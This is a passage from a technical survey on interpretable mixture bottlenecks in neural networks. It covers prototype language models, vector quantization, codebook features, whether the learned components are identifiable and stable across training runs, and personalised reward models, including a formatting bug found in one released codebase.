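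Removing a component gives causal evidence of what it does in a mixture. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles favours the pronoun that fits the stereotype. In sentences such as "My CEO said that", they measured the ratio of the favoured pronoun's probability to the other's, which would be 1 for an unbiased model. Deleting sense 10 from the job titles lowered the ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and reducing the sense by the best amount for each title lowered the ratio to 2.16. Removing a gender direction from the transformer's word vectors lowered its ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. The sentences were simple, with one job title each, but the result shows that what a sense does alone can predict the effect of removing it.

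A sense vector's contribution is exact because it is linear, but it isn't necessarily meaningful. Hewitt and colleagues point out that if there are as many independent sense vectors as coordinates, a complex enough weighting network could use them as an arbitrary basis. They also warn that lists of top words show only a small part of what a sense does, because each sense scores every word in the vocabulary. The linear layer explains only the last step, and why the transformer produced those weights is as hard to explain as anything else a transformer does.

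*NeuroView* (Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2021), an earlier work on image classifiers, shows a different limit. It squeezed the outputs of a network's units into the range from 0 to 1 and connected every unit in every layer to one linear classifier. On ten types of scene, accuracy stayed within about two points of the ordinary network in five of six architectures and rose by ten points in the sixth. The classifier's weights show, for instance, that units for chequered textures count towards "ballroom" and units for sky count against it. But changing a unit in an early layer also changes the later units it feeds, so its weight in the linear classifier shows only its direct effect.

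### Prototypes tied to training examples

A linear output layer guarantees that contributions add up, but a component can still be a vector unlike anything the network produces on real text. PRISM, a language model from Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, deals with both problems. It compares the transformer's final vector h with a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. It keeps the k highest similarities, sets any negative ones to zero, and uses them as the weights a_i. The word scores are then

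Wh = Wr + a₁Wp₁ + … + a_kWp_k

where W is the output layer, p₁ to p_k are the chosen prototypes, and r is a residual that acts as a bypass, as in Steerling. The weights need not sum to one.

The loss has two extra terms. One pulls each prototype towards the closest internal vector in the current batch of text, and the other pulls each internal vector towards its closest prototype. On a dataset of children's stories, these terms raised the typical similarity between a prototype and its nearest real vector from 0.18 to 0.99, while the prediction loss rose only from 1.244 to 1.251. A prototype tested alone is therefore close, at least in direction, to a real vector that the output layer has received. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an already trained model, the similarity reached only 0.47.

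In one story, the model has to continue the phrase "it can be fixed with a little". A prototype for set phrases supplies most of the score for "bit", one for practical actions and one for social support both raise "help", and a fourth raises "love", "care" and "effort". Twelve other prototypes and the residual also contribute. So even an exact breakdown of a prediction can have more parts than a person would want to read. Across the validation stories, deleting the prototypes raised the loss by 8.08. Deleting the residual, which bypasses the prototypes, raised it by 0.64, which multiplies the perplexity by about 1.9, so the residual also matters to the predictions.

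At larger sizes, PRISM models are visibly less accurate than ordinary ones. Ley and colleagues trained both kinds on the same ten billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on seven standard tests.

| Model size and training text | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, PRISM | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million, educational web text | 21.45 | 23.56 | 44.2% | 42.9% |
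| 760 million, educational web text | 16.18 | 18.38 | 47.4% | 45.2% |
| 1.6 billion, educational web text | 15.24 | 15.96 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1.6 billion, broader mixture | 15.50 | 17.90 | 49.7% | 47.3% |

PRISM had worse perplexity than the ordinary model every time, though it matched the ordinary model's accuracy once. On the broader mixture, PRISM needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's performance at 10 billion.

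As evidence that the prototypes are meaningful, Ley and colleagues show them next to the training passages that activate them. For example, a prototype that makes "streams", "rivers" and "ponds" more likely is active in a passage about chemicals entering waterways. They chose these examples partly because the words and passages visibly agreed, and a language model wrote the labels, so the examples don't show how many of the 16,384 prototypes are this clear.

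They also tested control by flagging 86 prototypes whose top words were sexual and suppressing them while the model wrote. Across 50,000 pairs of texts, a language model judge's rating of unsafe content fell from 0.67 to 0.15 on a scale of 0 to 2, and its rating of quality stayed at about 1.0. The suppression was stronger than removal because it subtracted five times each prototype's contribution, so an active prototype went from adding its usual amount to subtracting four times that amount. The result shows that the vectors point in a useful direction, but it is weaker evidence of what they do at their normal weights. Generating text also complicates linearity, because each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small change to one word's score can change the rest of the passage.

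### Hard selection and how training gets past it

If the network only ever uses one component at a time, testing a component alone gives the decoder the kind of input it normally receives. Vector quantization works this way. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), the encoder produces a vector, the network replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned table of codes, and the decoder receives that code.

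The encoder is difficult to train because a tiny change in its output usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the decoder's output doesn't change and the encoder's gradient is zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, is to compute the gradient at the code and copy it to the encoder's output as if the code had not replaced that output.

Suppose the codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the encoder produces (0.8, 0.3). The decoder receives the nearest code, (1, 0). If the gradient there is (0.5, −1), the loss would fall if the first coordinate decreased and the second increased. Copying this gradient to the encoder with a step size of 0.4 moves its output to (0.6, 0.7), which is closer to (0, 1), so the next time this input appears the network selects the other code. The switch may not lower the loss, since the gradient describes only small changes around (1, 0). *Variable-rate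 discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that the copied gradients are biased for the encoder but still work.

The codes need their own training signal, because the copied gradient skips them. Two further terms supply it and keep the encoder in step:

‖sg[e] − c‖² + β‖e − sg[c]‖²

Here e is the encoder's output, c is the chosen code, and sg means that training treats the enclosed vector as fixed. The first term moves the code towards the encoder's outputs, and the second keeps those outputs near the code. Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 made little difference. A code that no input selects is not updated and may remain unused. *Generative Models* (2026) still presents the same copying step and the same two terms.

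On small photographs, the quantized model needed 4.67 bits for each colour value, against 4.51 for a similar model with continuous internal vectors, so hard selection required about 4% more bits. The evidence that the codes carry meaning comes from speech. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on speech without giving it phoneme (speech sound) labels. It had 128 possible codes and used 25 per second of sound. They then matched each code to the phoneme that most often occurred with it. Out of 41 phonemes, the code alone identified the right one 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme.

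But a decoder for speech or images receives many codes at once. Van den Oord and colleagues used a grid of 32 by 32 codes in one of their image models, and nothing restricts how its decoder combines neighbouring codes. They say in a footnote that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it, in which case matching each code to one phoneme would understate what the codes contain. So even when hard selection allows only one code at each position, testing a code alone may not show what it does in combination with codes at other positions.

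### Soft weights that end up near the corners

A gentler approach keeps a softmax during training and lets the weights become one-hot gradually. Van den Oord and colleagues tried training a version of this from scratch, but it failed because the decoder always learned to undo the softening, so no real selection took place. This gives experimental support to the worry that a decoder might amplify small differences between mixture weights.

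Niu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Maximized Soft Variable Discretization for Self-Supervised Image Representation Learning*, changed the loss instead of the temperature. Their network describes an image with 102 groups of 80 weights, each produced by its own softmax. In training it sees two altered versions of every image, such as different crops, and for each group the loss includes

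−log(q · q′)

where q and q′ are the weights for the two versions. If both are (0.5, 0.5), the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If both are (0.9, 0.1), it is 0.20. It reaches zero only when both are the same one-hot vector, so the loss rewards certainty as well as agreement. Another term spreads the images evenly over the 80 choices and makes the groups independent of one another, which stops the network from giving every image the same answer.

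After training, 91.18% of the groups had a weight above 0.9 and 81.25% had one above 0.99. That leaves about nine groups in a typical image with no weight above 0.9. A simple classifier trained on the network's features named the right one of 1,000 object types 73.6% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the two most similar methods and 74.3% for the best rival. However, the classifier used an earlier layer, before the softmax, so its score doesn't measure how much accuracy would be lost if all the information had to pass through the nearly one-hot weights. The network also has no decoder after those weights, so there is no single-component output to inspect.

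Niu and colleagues looked at the images assigned to each choice. Some choices in one group had images that shared a texture, such as dots, while some in another had images that shared a shape or showed repeated objects. A picture of red mushrooms was assigned to dots in the first group and to repeated objects in the second. They show only a handful of the 8,160 choices and say they cannot ensure that all of them match familiar attributes.

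### Sums of a few codes

Using only one code at a time is very restrictive for a language model. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted a table of codes at many points in trained transformers, then trained them further. At each point, the model replaces its internal vector with the unweighted sum of the k codes most similar to it. Dividing that sum by k would give a mixture with k equal weights. The straight-through estimator again passes gradients through the choice of codes, and an added loss keeps the codes close to the vectors they replace.

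The first test used sequences with a known structure, produced by an artificial system that moves among 100 states. Each state is written as two digits and can lead to ten others. A small transformer with one code active at each point had codes for individual states and 686 codes for particular digits within a state, in layers with only 128 neurons. When a code for a state was active, the system was in that state 97.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron. Replacing the active codes with those for another state in all the feedforward layers together made the predictions almost the same as if the system had been in that state. Changing a single layer had a much smaller effect, so someone who tested only one code in one layer would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

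This version also had the largest drop in performance, making valid moves 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary transformer. Using larger tables and allowing 128 codes at each point raised this to 95.8%, but each sum then had 128 parts.

The experiments on real text mainly used models with codes only in the attention heads, eight at a time. The feedforward layers were unrestricted, so the codes were not a strict bottleneck. On Wikipedia articles, a model with 410 million parameters had a loss of 2.74 with the codes and 2.41 without them. An ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 2.72, so the restriction raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model by more than half. With 64 codes per head, the loss was 2.55. Gao and colleagues consider it an open question how the method behaves in larger models.

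Tamkin and colleagues' steering experiment comes closest to directly comparing a component in a mixture with the same component alone. They looked for codes that were active throughout texts on one topic, then switched them on while the model generated text. In one version, the topic code replaced the least similar of the eight codes in a head, so it was usually combined with seven others. In the other, eight copies of the topic code replaced all eight. The table gives the share of generated texts that mentioned the topic.

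| Topic | No steering | Topic code among others | Topic code alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The effect had the same direction in both versions for all four topics, which supports the single-component test, but its size differed. For songs, the code raised the share by 65 percentage points alone and by 12.5 among other codes. The larger figures also come from inputs that did not occur in training, because the model can select each code only once and so never produces eight copies of one code by itself.

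## Whether the data determine one set of components

Even if a component does the same thing alone as it does in mixtures, another set of components might fit the data equally well and give different results in the single-component test. The results of inspecting one set would then depend partly on the random numbers used to start training. The components are identifiable if the data determine them uniquely, apart from their order. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, review this question for methods that write each data point as a weighted sum of a few vectors. They also ignore changes of scale, such as doubling a vector and halving its weights, but requiring the weights to sum to one rules these out.

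### Weights without limits

Suppose the weights can take any values, including negative ones. If V is the matrix with the K components as its columns and w is the list of weights, the mixture is z = Vw. For any invertible matrix R with K rows and columns,

z = Vw = (VR)(R⁻¹w)

so the components VR with the weights R⁻¹w produce exactly the same z. The decoder receives the same vector for every input, and no prediction changes.

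For example, the components (1, 0) and (0, 1) with weights 3 and 2 give z = (3, 2). If R has the columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), these become the new components, the weights become 1 and 2, and z is still (3, 2). But testing the second component alone now shows what the decoder does with (1, 1) instead of (0, 1). *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses unrestricted weights to model people's preferences and concludes that its individual components have no meaning. It reports only quantities that R leaves unchanged.

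By contrast, rotating the whole space and having the decoder undo the rotation changes the components' coordinates but not the output of any single-component test.

### What the simplex leaves open

A mixture bottleneck allows far fewer choices of R, because the new weights R⁻¹w must also be non-negative and sum to one for every input. If the weights vary enough across inputs, the new weights can sum to one only if each column of R does. This excludes the R in the example, whose second column sums to 2. For the new weights to be non-negative as well, the new components must still enclose every mixture that the network uses, and any set that does so will fit.

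Suppose z is a single number that lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for every input, and the decoder turns it into a voice with a pitch of 100 + 100z hertz. The components 0 and 1 can produce all these values if the weight on the second component is z. The components 0.2 and 0.8 can too, if that weight is (z − 0.2)/0.6, which runs from 1/6 to 5/6.

| Components | Weight on the second component | Pitch of each component alone |
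|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 100 and 200 Hz |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 1/6 to 5/6 | 120 and 180 Hz |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0 to 1 | 130 and 170 Hz |

All three networks produce the same voice for every input, but a person who tests the components one at a time gets three different answers. Any other pair with one number at or below 0.3 and the other at or above 0.7 would also fit. (Softmax can only approach the last row.)

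The designer's choice of training objective may still favour one pair of components, even though the data do not. Mehta suggests rewarding a larger sum of squared weights to push weights towards the corners, and this reward favours the narrowest pair. A penalty on large scores favours wider pairs, because the encoder needs score differences of up to 0.85 with the components 0 and 1, and up to 1.61 with 0.2 and 0.8.

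### Pure cases

The best-known way to restore uniqueness is to assume separability, which means that for every component, at least one input contains only that component. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2020) notes that this is called the pure-pixel assumption in satellite image analysis and the anchor-word assumption in topic modelling. A pure pixel shows a single material, such as bare soil. An anchor word has a reasonable probability in one topic and almost none in the others, and *Learning Topic Models* (2012) gives "soccer" as an anchor word for sports. A document about sports need not contain the word, but any document that does is almost certainly at least partly about sports.

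Pure cases are easy to recognise in principle, because no mixture of the other data points can reproduce them. If the data are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, 0.3 and 0.7 are mixtures of 0 and 1, but neither 0 nor 1 is a mixture of the other points.

Data that include pure cases, meaning points made of a single component, can still fit a wider set of components. For example, data that fill the range from 0 to 1 are mixtures of 0 and 1, but also of −1 and 2. To rule out wider sets, we must also require that every component in any alternative set appears in the data as a pure case. Each component in one set is then a data point, and therefore a mixture of the components in the other set. Each set encloses the other, so they must be the same.

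Recording the weights on real inputs also helps show whether the data determine the components. If every component gets a weight close to 1 on some inputs, the data contain nearly pure cases of each. If a component's weight never exceeds 0.7, its position depends on other assumptions or on chance.

To show what may happen without a guarantee of uniqueness, Fu and colleagues reproduce five topics that each of two methods found in 1,683 news articles. Latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model with no known guarantee, put words from a car workers' strike and a school shooting into one topic and spread words about a White House scandal over several. A method with a guarantee under mild conditions gave each story its own topic. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from identifiability.

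### The smallest enclosing set

Another approach is to choose the set of components that encloses the data in the smallest volume. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) describes a theorem showing that this recovers the true components if the weights sum to one and are "sufficiently scattered", even when the data contain no pure cases.

For three components, the weights are sufficiently scattered only if they surround the circle that touches all three sides of the triangle and extend a little beyond it. If the data filled exactly that circle, we could turn the triangle to any angle and still enclose the data, so there would be no single smallest triangle.

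Suppose the inputs use the weights 0.7, 0.3 and 0, in all six possible orders. These six points surround the circle inscribed in the true triangle, and the true triangle is the smallest one that encloses them, although no input is pure. With the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0, an upside-down triangle with 64% of the true triangle's area encloses the points, and one of its corners corresponds to the weights (0.6, 0.6, −0.2). Choosing the smallest triangle would then give the wrong components. *Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* warns of such failures when the data are highly mixed. With two components, the rule always returns the ends of the data, such as 0.3 and 0.7, so it finds the true components only if the data include pure cases of both.

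Noise makes exact enclosure impossible, but *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) proves that a version of the method still identifies the components if the data are spread somewhat more widely than the noiseless case requires.

Archetypal analysis, which Cutler and Breiman introduced in 1994, approximates each data point by a mixture of components and requires each component to be a mixture of data points. In the pitch example, the components can't go outside the range from 0.3 to 0.7 and must reach both ends to reproduce the data, so they have to be 0.3 and 0.7. Wedenborg and colleagues build the corners of their polytopal network this way. The requirement also keeps the single-component test close to inputs that the decoder has received. But it can reduce accuracy, because if the data fill a square and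 there are three components, the largest triangle the components can form covers only half the square.

### When the encoder and decoder can change too

These results treat the mixtures as fixed data. In a bottleneck, training also shapes the encoder and decoder, and if both are flexible enough they can rearrange the mixtures. With three components, the possible weights form a triangle. We can stretch and slide this triangle like a rubber sheet, without tearing or folding it, so that it covers the same area but each old corner lies in the middle of a side. If the encoder makes this change and the decoder reverses it, every prediction stays the same, but testing a component alone now gives the output that an equal mixture of two components gave before. This can happen even if the data include pure cases of all three components.

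Another advantage of a linear decoder is that it can't reverse such a change. Its outputs are mixtures of the K single-component outputs, so if the network reproduces its targets accurately, the results about pure cases and smallest sets apply to the outputs themselves.

The best-known negative result about flexible models comes from Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates follows one underlying factor, such as an object's colour or position. Their theorem assumes that the data come from two or more hidden factors that are statistically independent and have a probability density. It then proves that infinitely many one-to-one functions f leave the distribution of the factors unchanged, although almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z)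 depends on every coordinate of z. (Here z is the list of factors, not a mixture.)

If two independent factors both follow the standard bell curve, rotating them by 45 degrees gives (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2, which are also independent and follow the same curve. A model that starts from the rotated factors and rotates them back before generating data produces exactly the same data. A learner that has only the data can't tell which pair is the real one, and if it separates one pair, it mixes the other. The theorem also covers other distributions, including uniform ones that a rotation would change. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even unlimited data would not resolve the ambiguity.

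The theorem assumes that the data could come from any model. Locatello and colleagues say that learning may still succeed in practice if real data have some structure and the method favours solutions with that structure. The theorem also assumes that the learner has no labels, so it doesn't apply to concept bottlenecks trained on named concepts. It doesn't apply directly to mixture weights either, because they sum to one and so can't be independent, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors. The rubber-sheet example shows that the weights can be ambiguous in the same way.

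Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods with six settings each and 50 random seeds (the numbers that fix the random starting values). The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. None of the six methods used a mixture bottleneck, so these percentages may not apply to models that do.

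### The same layer with and without readable units

Two equally accurate descriptions of a layer can differ greatly in readability. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured this in AlexNet, an image classifier they trained to recognise places. For each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer, they compared where in each image the unit was most active with regions that people had labelled as lamps, wheels, textures and so on. If the overlap was large enough, they counted the unit as a detector of that concept.

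They then rotated the layer's coordinates at random and counted the concept detectors again. The rotated layer distinguished images exactly as well as before, but it had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. Smaller rotations reduced the number less.

The drop in detectors after a random rotation shows that training had not chosen the coordinates arbitrarily. Szegedy and colleagues' earlier comparison with random combinations of neurons had suggested that about as many detectors would remain. AlexNet applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which distinguishes its axes from other directions. This may be why De Varda and colleagues saw a much smaller drop in a part of language models without such a function. In a mixture bottleneck, something other than accuracy can likewise lead training to a readable set of components, but researchers have to check that it did.

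### Agreement between training runs

A simple check is to retrain with a different random seed and compare the components. Most of the evidence comes from sparse autoencoders. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of them on the same language model, with the same data in the same order. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the vectors that detect the matched features and between the vectors that represent them in the output.

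Separate training runs shared only 42% of about 33,000 directions for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B. Smaller dictionaries, longer training, and an L1 penalty in place of a fixed number of active directions increased the agreement. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the directions found in only one run still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting where it was active. The direction paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and a vague description. So a clear meaning is no evidence that another run would find the same component, and one run can miss components that people would have found useful.

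Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more encouraging account. They trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 directions, and measured how often each direction reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most directions either came back in nearly every run or in almost none. (The figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the output vectors.)

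The model's predictions depended mostly on the stable directions. Removing some of them raised the model's prediction loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The four-to-one ratio was chosen because the unstable directions were active less often. Language models described 39% of the unstable directions as responding to fragments of words, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

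The unstable directions lay mostly in a smaller region of the space, and that region reappeared across runs even though the individual directions did not. Two runs can produce the same plane but different pairs of directions to describe it. This is the same freedom that R gives, confined to part of the space. Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered the region that the features spanned but not the features themselves. The data may therefore determine a group of components together but not each one separately, so differences between runs don't show that the components are noise.

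### Making the runs agree

A designer can also constrain the method so that separate runs find similar directions. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) applied archetypal analysis to sparse autoencoders for vision models. They clustered the model's internal vectors into 32,000 groups and required every direction in the dictionary to be a mixture of the group centres. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance away from such a mixture. They measured stability as the average cosine similarity of matched directions over four runs.

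The table shows results for the vision model DINOv2, including those from two older factorization methods. The last column shows how accurately the best single direction for each object indicated whether that object was present in an artificial image. Each image combined four objects from a set of 9 to 20.

| Method | Variance reconstructed | Stability | Accuracy on known objects |
|---|---|---|---|
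| Standard sparse autoencoder (TopK) | 89.5% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The archetypal version was much more stable, and its reconstructions were almost as accurate. But part of this stability may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published code, the cluster centres stay fixed and each direction starts at one of them, so runs that share the centres begin with the same dictionary. A standard autoencoder starts from random directions.

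The last column is stronger evidence because the researchers knew the right answers there. Always answering "absent" would be correct in 56% to 80% of cases, depending on the number of objects, so the standard autoencoder's 0.81 is not impressive, but the archetypal version's 0.94 is a real gain. Stability isn't enough, because a method that always makes the same mistake would be perfectly stable. Convex NMF is as stable as the archetypal version but did worst at finding the objects.

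Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, went further and trained several sets of components to agree. Their system classifies medical images, such as those of skin lesions and blood cells. For each dataset they trained three bottlenecks from different seeds, each with 144 learned concepts, and then grouped the concepts into four to six axes. Each axis is a scale between two groups of concepts that favour different diagnoses, not a component in a softmax mixture. The three sets of axes start from one common solution, and a term in the loss is lower when they place the same images at the same positions.

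On the five datasets, the worst-matched axis had a correlation between 0.85 and 0.99 across the three sets. When Huang and colleagues removed the agreement term for the skin images, the typical axis still matched at 0.84, but the worst fell to 0.19. They describe the agreement on every axis as "enforced, not emergent". Sharing one set of axes doesn't reduce accuracy, because each prediction is exactly the sum of the axes' contributions and a fixed term for each class. The high correlations show that three bottlenecks can share one set, but not that the data allow only that set. Testing this would require training another three bottlenecks from a new starting point and comparing the two results.

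Some axes do match facts the system never received. One axis for blood cells ordered five stages of maturation almost correctly (rank correlation 0.87), although the training labels merged the stages into two classes. Agreement between runs could not have shown that the axis tracks maturation. But Huang and colleagues say that no axis is guaranteed to represent a single clinical variable.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same finished model share that model's coordinates, so their directions can be compared directly. But retraining a mixture bottleneck changes the whole network, so similar components can have unrelated coordinates. Researchers can instead correlate the weights that two networks give to the same inputs, much as Huang and colleagues did with positions on their axes. Correlation, however, misses the ambiguity in the pitch example. The weights for the components 0 and 1 correlate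 perfectly with the weights for 0.2 and 0.8, even though the components alone produce 100 and 200 Hz in one network and 120 and 180 Hz in the other. Comparing the single-component outputs as well would reveal the difference.

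## Whether accurate predictions show that the components are real

The pitch example showed that networks with different components can make identical predictions. Even so, designers often cite accuracy as evidence for their components. Reward models are a good test of this argument. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people like them, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Several recent designs represent each person's taste as a mixture of a few shared components, and Eldagla and colleagues have examined one of these designs closely.

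### Learning from preference pairs

A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. The Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards of the two answers, r₁ and r₂, into the probability that the person prefers the first:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have rewards of 2 and 1, the probability that the first is chosen is 0.73, and with equal rewards it is 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The usual test is accuracy on new pairs, which is how often the chosen answer gets the higher reward, compared with half the time for guessing.

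An ordinary reward model gives an answer the same reward whoever is reading it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe one user who prefers formal answers and another who prefers casual ones. A shared reward model averages their preferences and gives formal and casual answers about the same reward, which suits neither.

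### People as mixtures of tastes

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model that turns a prompt and an answer into a vector e of 4,096 numbers. Their components are K vectors of the same size, v₁ to v_K, called reward directions. Each user has K softmax weights, and the user's reward for the answer is

r = w₁(v₁ · e) + … + w_K(v_K · e)

If one component gives an answer a reward of 3 and another gives it −1, a user with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 gives it 2, and a user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 gives it −0.2. Training fits the components and each user's weights to everyone's choices. For a new user, the components stay fixed and only the K weights are fitted. The layer is a bottleneck for information about the user, but the answer affects the reward through e.

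Researchers share components mainly because most people supply too few comparisons to train their own reward model. Bose and colleagues had fewer than four training examples per person in one dataset. They also argue that sorting people by demographics or personality ignores differences within each group, and that people find it hard to state their own weights.

An earlier design, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), gives each user an ideal point, and answers closer to it are more likely to please that user. The ideal point is a mixture of K prototypes, which depend on the prompt in a second version of the model. Chen, Rege and colleagues object to designers deciding beforehand which qualities matter, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In a later version of the work, also titled *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove for a simplified model that, with enough users, the number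 of comparisons needed from each one grows with K and not with the size of the vectors. They also note that the design does not work for new users whose tastes lie outside the region enclosed by the prototypes.

Lee and colleagues keep the softmax weights but compute them from how close a user is to each component in a separate space of preferences. They describe the components as styles, such as conciseness, formality or empathy, and report higher accuracy than LoRe and PAL. But the components start out random, and nothing in the loss ties any of them to conciseness. An extra term keeps apart the positions that determine the weights, but it doesn't act on the rewards, so two components could be far apart and still reward the same answers.

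### What the reported accuracies compare

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on three datasets. One is PRISM (unrelated to the prototype model of the same name), a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. The table gives accuracy averaged over users in the training data and new users.

| Data | One shared reward | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 1,286 people | 62.5% | 64.9% | 71.0% |
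| Summaries of Reddit posts, 40 annotators | 63.7% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| 2,000 simulated users with very diverse tastes | 86.4% | 85.7% | 93.8% |

The simulated users are weak evidence about people. Each one is a mixture of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the data have exactly the form that LoRe assumes. The result shows that LoRe can learn such mixtures when they exist.

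PAL's results differ sharply between artificial and real tastes. In one test, Chen and colleagues used a version of the Reddit data in which most users prefer the longer summary and the rest the shorter one. PAL's accuracy was 92.8% for known users and 91.6% for new ones, compared with 58.9% and 55.4% for a standard method without personalisation. In another test, Chen and colleagues gave one group of users a taste for reddish images and another a taste for bluish ones. PAL reached 95.2% and a shared reward 75.4%. But on annotators' choices between summaries in the 2024 paper, extra prototypes made almost no difference, with accuracy of 59.3% for one prototype, 59.7% for five and 59.5% for ten.

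They suspect that the data contain little disagreement, because annotators follow strict rules and some projects keep only those who agree with the researchers. In one image dataset, people who judged the same pair agreed 94% of the time.

An independent test was less favourable to PAL. In *SynthesizeMe!*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) selected PRISM pairs on which several AI judges disagreed, to focus on questions of taste. PAL scored 56.8% and 54.2% with two sizes of language model, while a reward model without personalisation scored 61.7% and 64.3%. The unpersonalised model had more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prototypes. But it shows that a model with a component for each kind of taste can predict choices less accurately than a model with none.

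### Inspecting one reward direction

Each of LoRe's components is a complete reward function, so the single-component test consists of scoring pairs of answers with one component and seeing which answers it favours. The results carry over exactly to mixtures because the reward is linear in the weights. They may not carry over in the first version of PAL, because it passes the mixture of prototypes through a small nonlinear network.

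Researchers can also compare a reward direction with directions for named concepts. Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as how confident they sounded. They used the average difference between the paired answers' vectors as the concept's direction and measured its cosine similarity to the reward direction. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so even a small similarity may not be due to chance.

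They applied this to a direction learned from the choices of 941 people in Community Alignment, a dataset covering five countries. The direction's similarity to the concept exceeded the chance level for seven of eleven concepts, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency. But the highest similarity was only 0.077, so the best-matching concept accounts for about 0.6% of the direction's squared length.

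The concept directions also depended on which language model wrote the text. For six concepts, Eldagla and colleagues repeated the procedure with a second model and the same prompts. The average similarity between the two versions was 0.67. For the concept of repetition it was −0.25, so the two directions were roughly perpendicular and pointed slightly away from each other. A label obtained this way needs checking with text from more than one model.

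### The formatting error

Eldagla and colleagues found an error in LoRe's released code while preparing to compare LoRe with their own method. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so the rejected answer reached the reward model with brackets, quotation marks and commas added, as in ['Try a smaller font']. A model could identify the chosen answer in every pair by the absence of brackets.

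The test pairs had the same flaw, so testing on new pairs did not reveal it. Accuracy was about 0.98, which on its own would have suggested an excellent model of human taste. But all K components had converged on the single direction that separated the two formats, so together they represented only a preference for text without brackets. Testing the components one at a time might have shown that they all ranked answers the same way.

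Eldagla and colleagues formatted both answers identically and discarded the 151 conversation turns, out of 12,999, that had no rejected answer. Accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model, and the components stopped collapsing. They also fixed a second error, which had made the baseline wrong as well. The code had used a column from an internal matrix of the pretrained model instead of the model's actual reward direction.

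According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the formatting error affected the published accuracies, but it is unclear by how much. The published figure for PRISM was 71.0%, not 98%, and a shared reward trained on the same kind of vectors, which could have used the brackets just as easily, scored only 62.5%.

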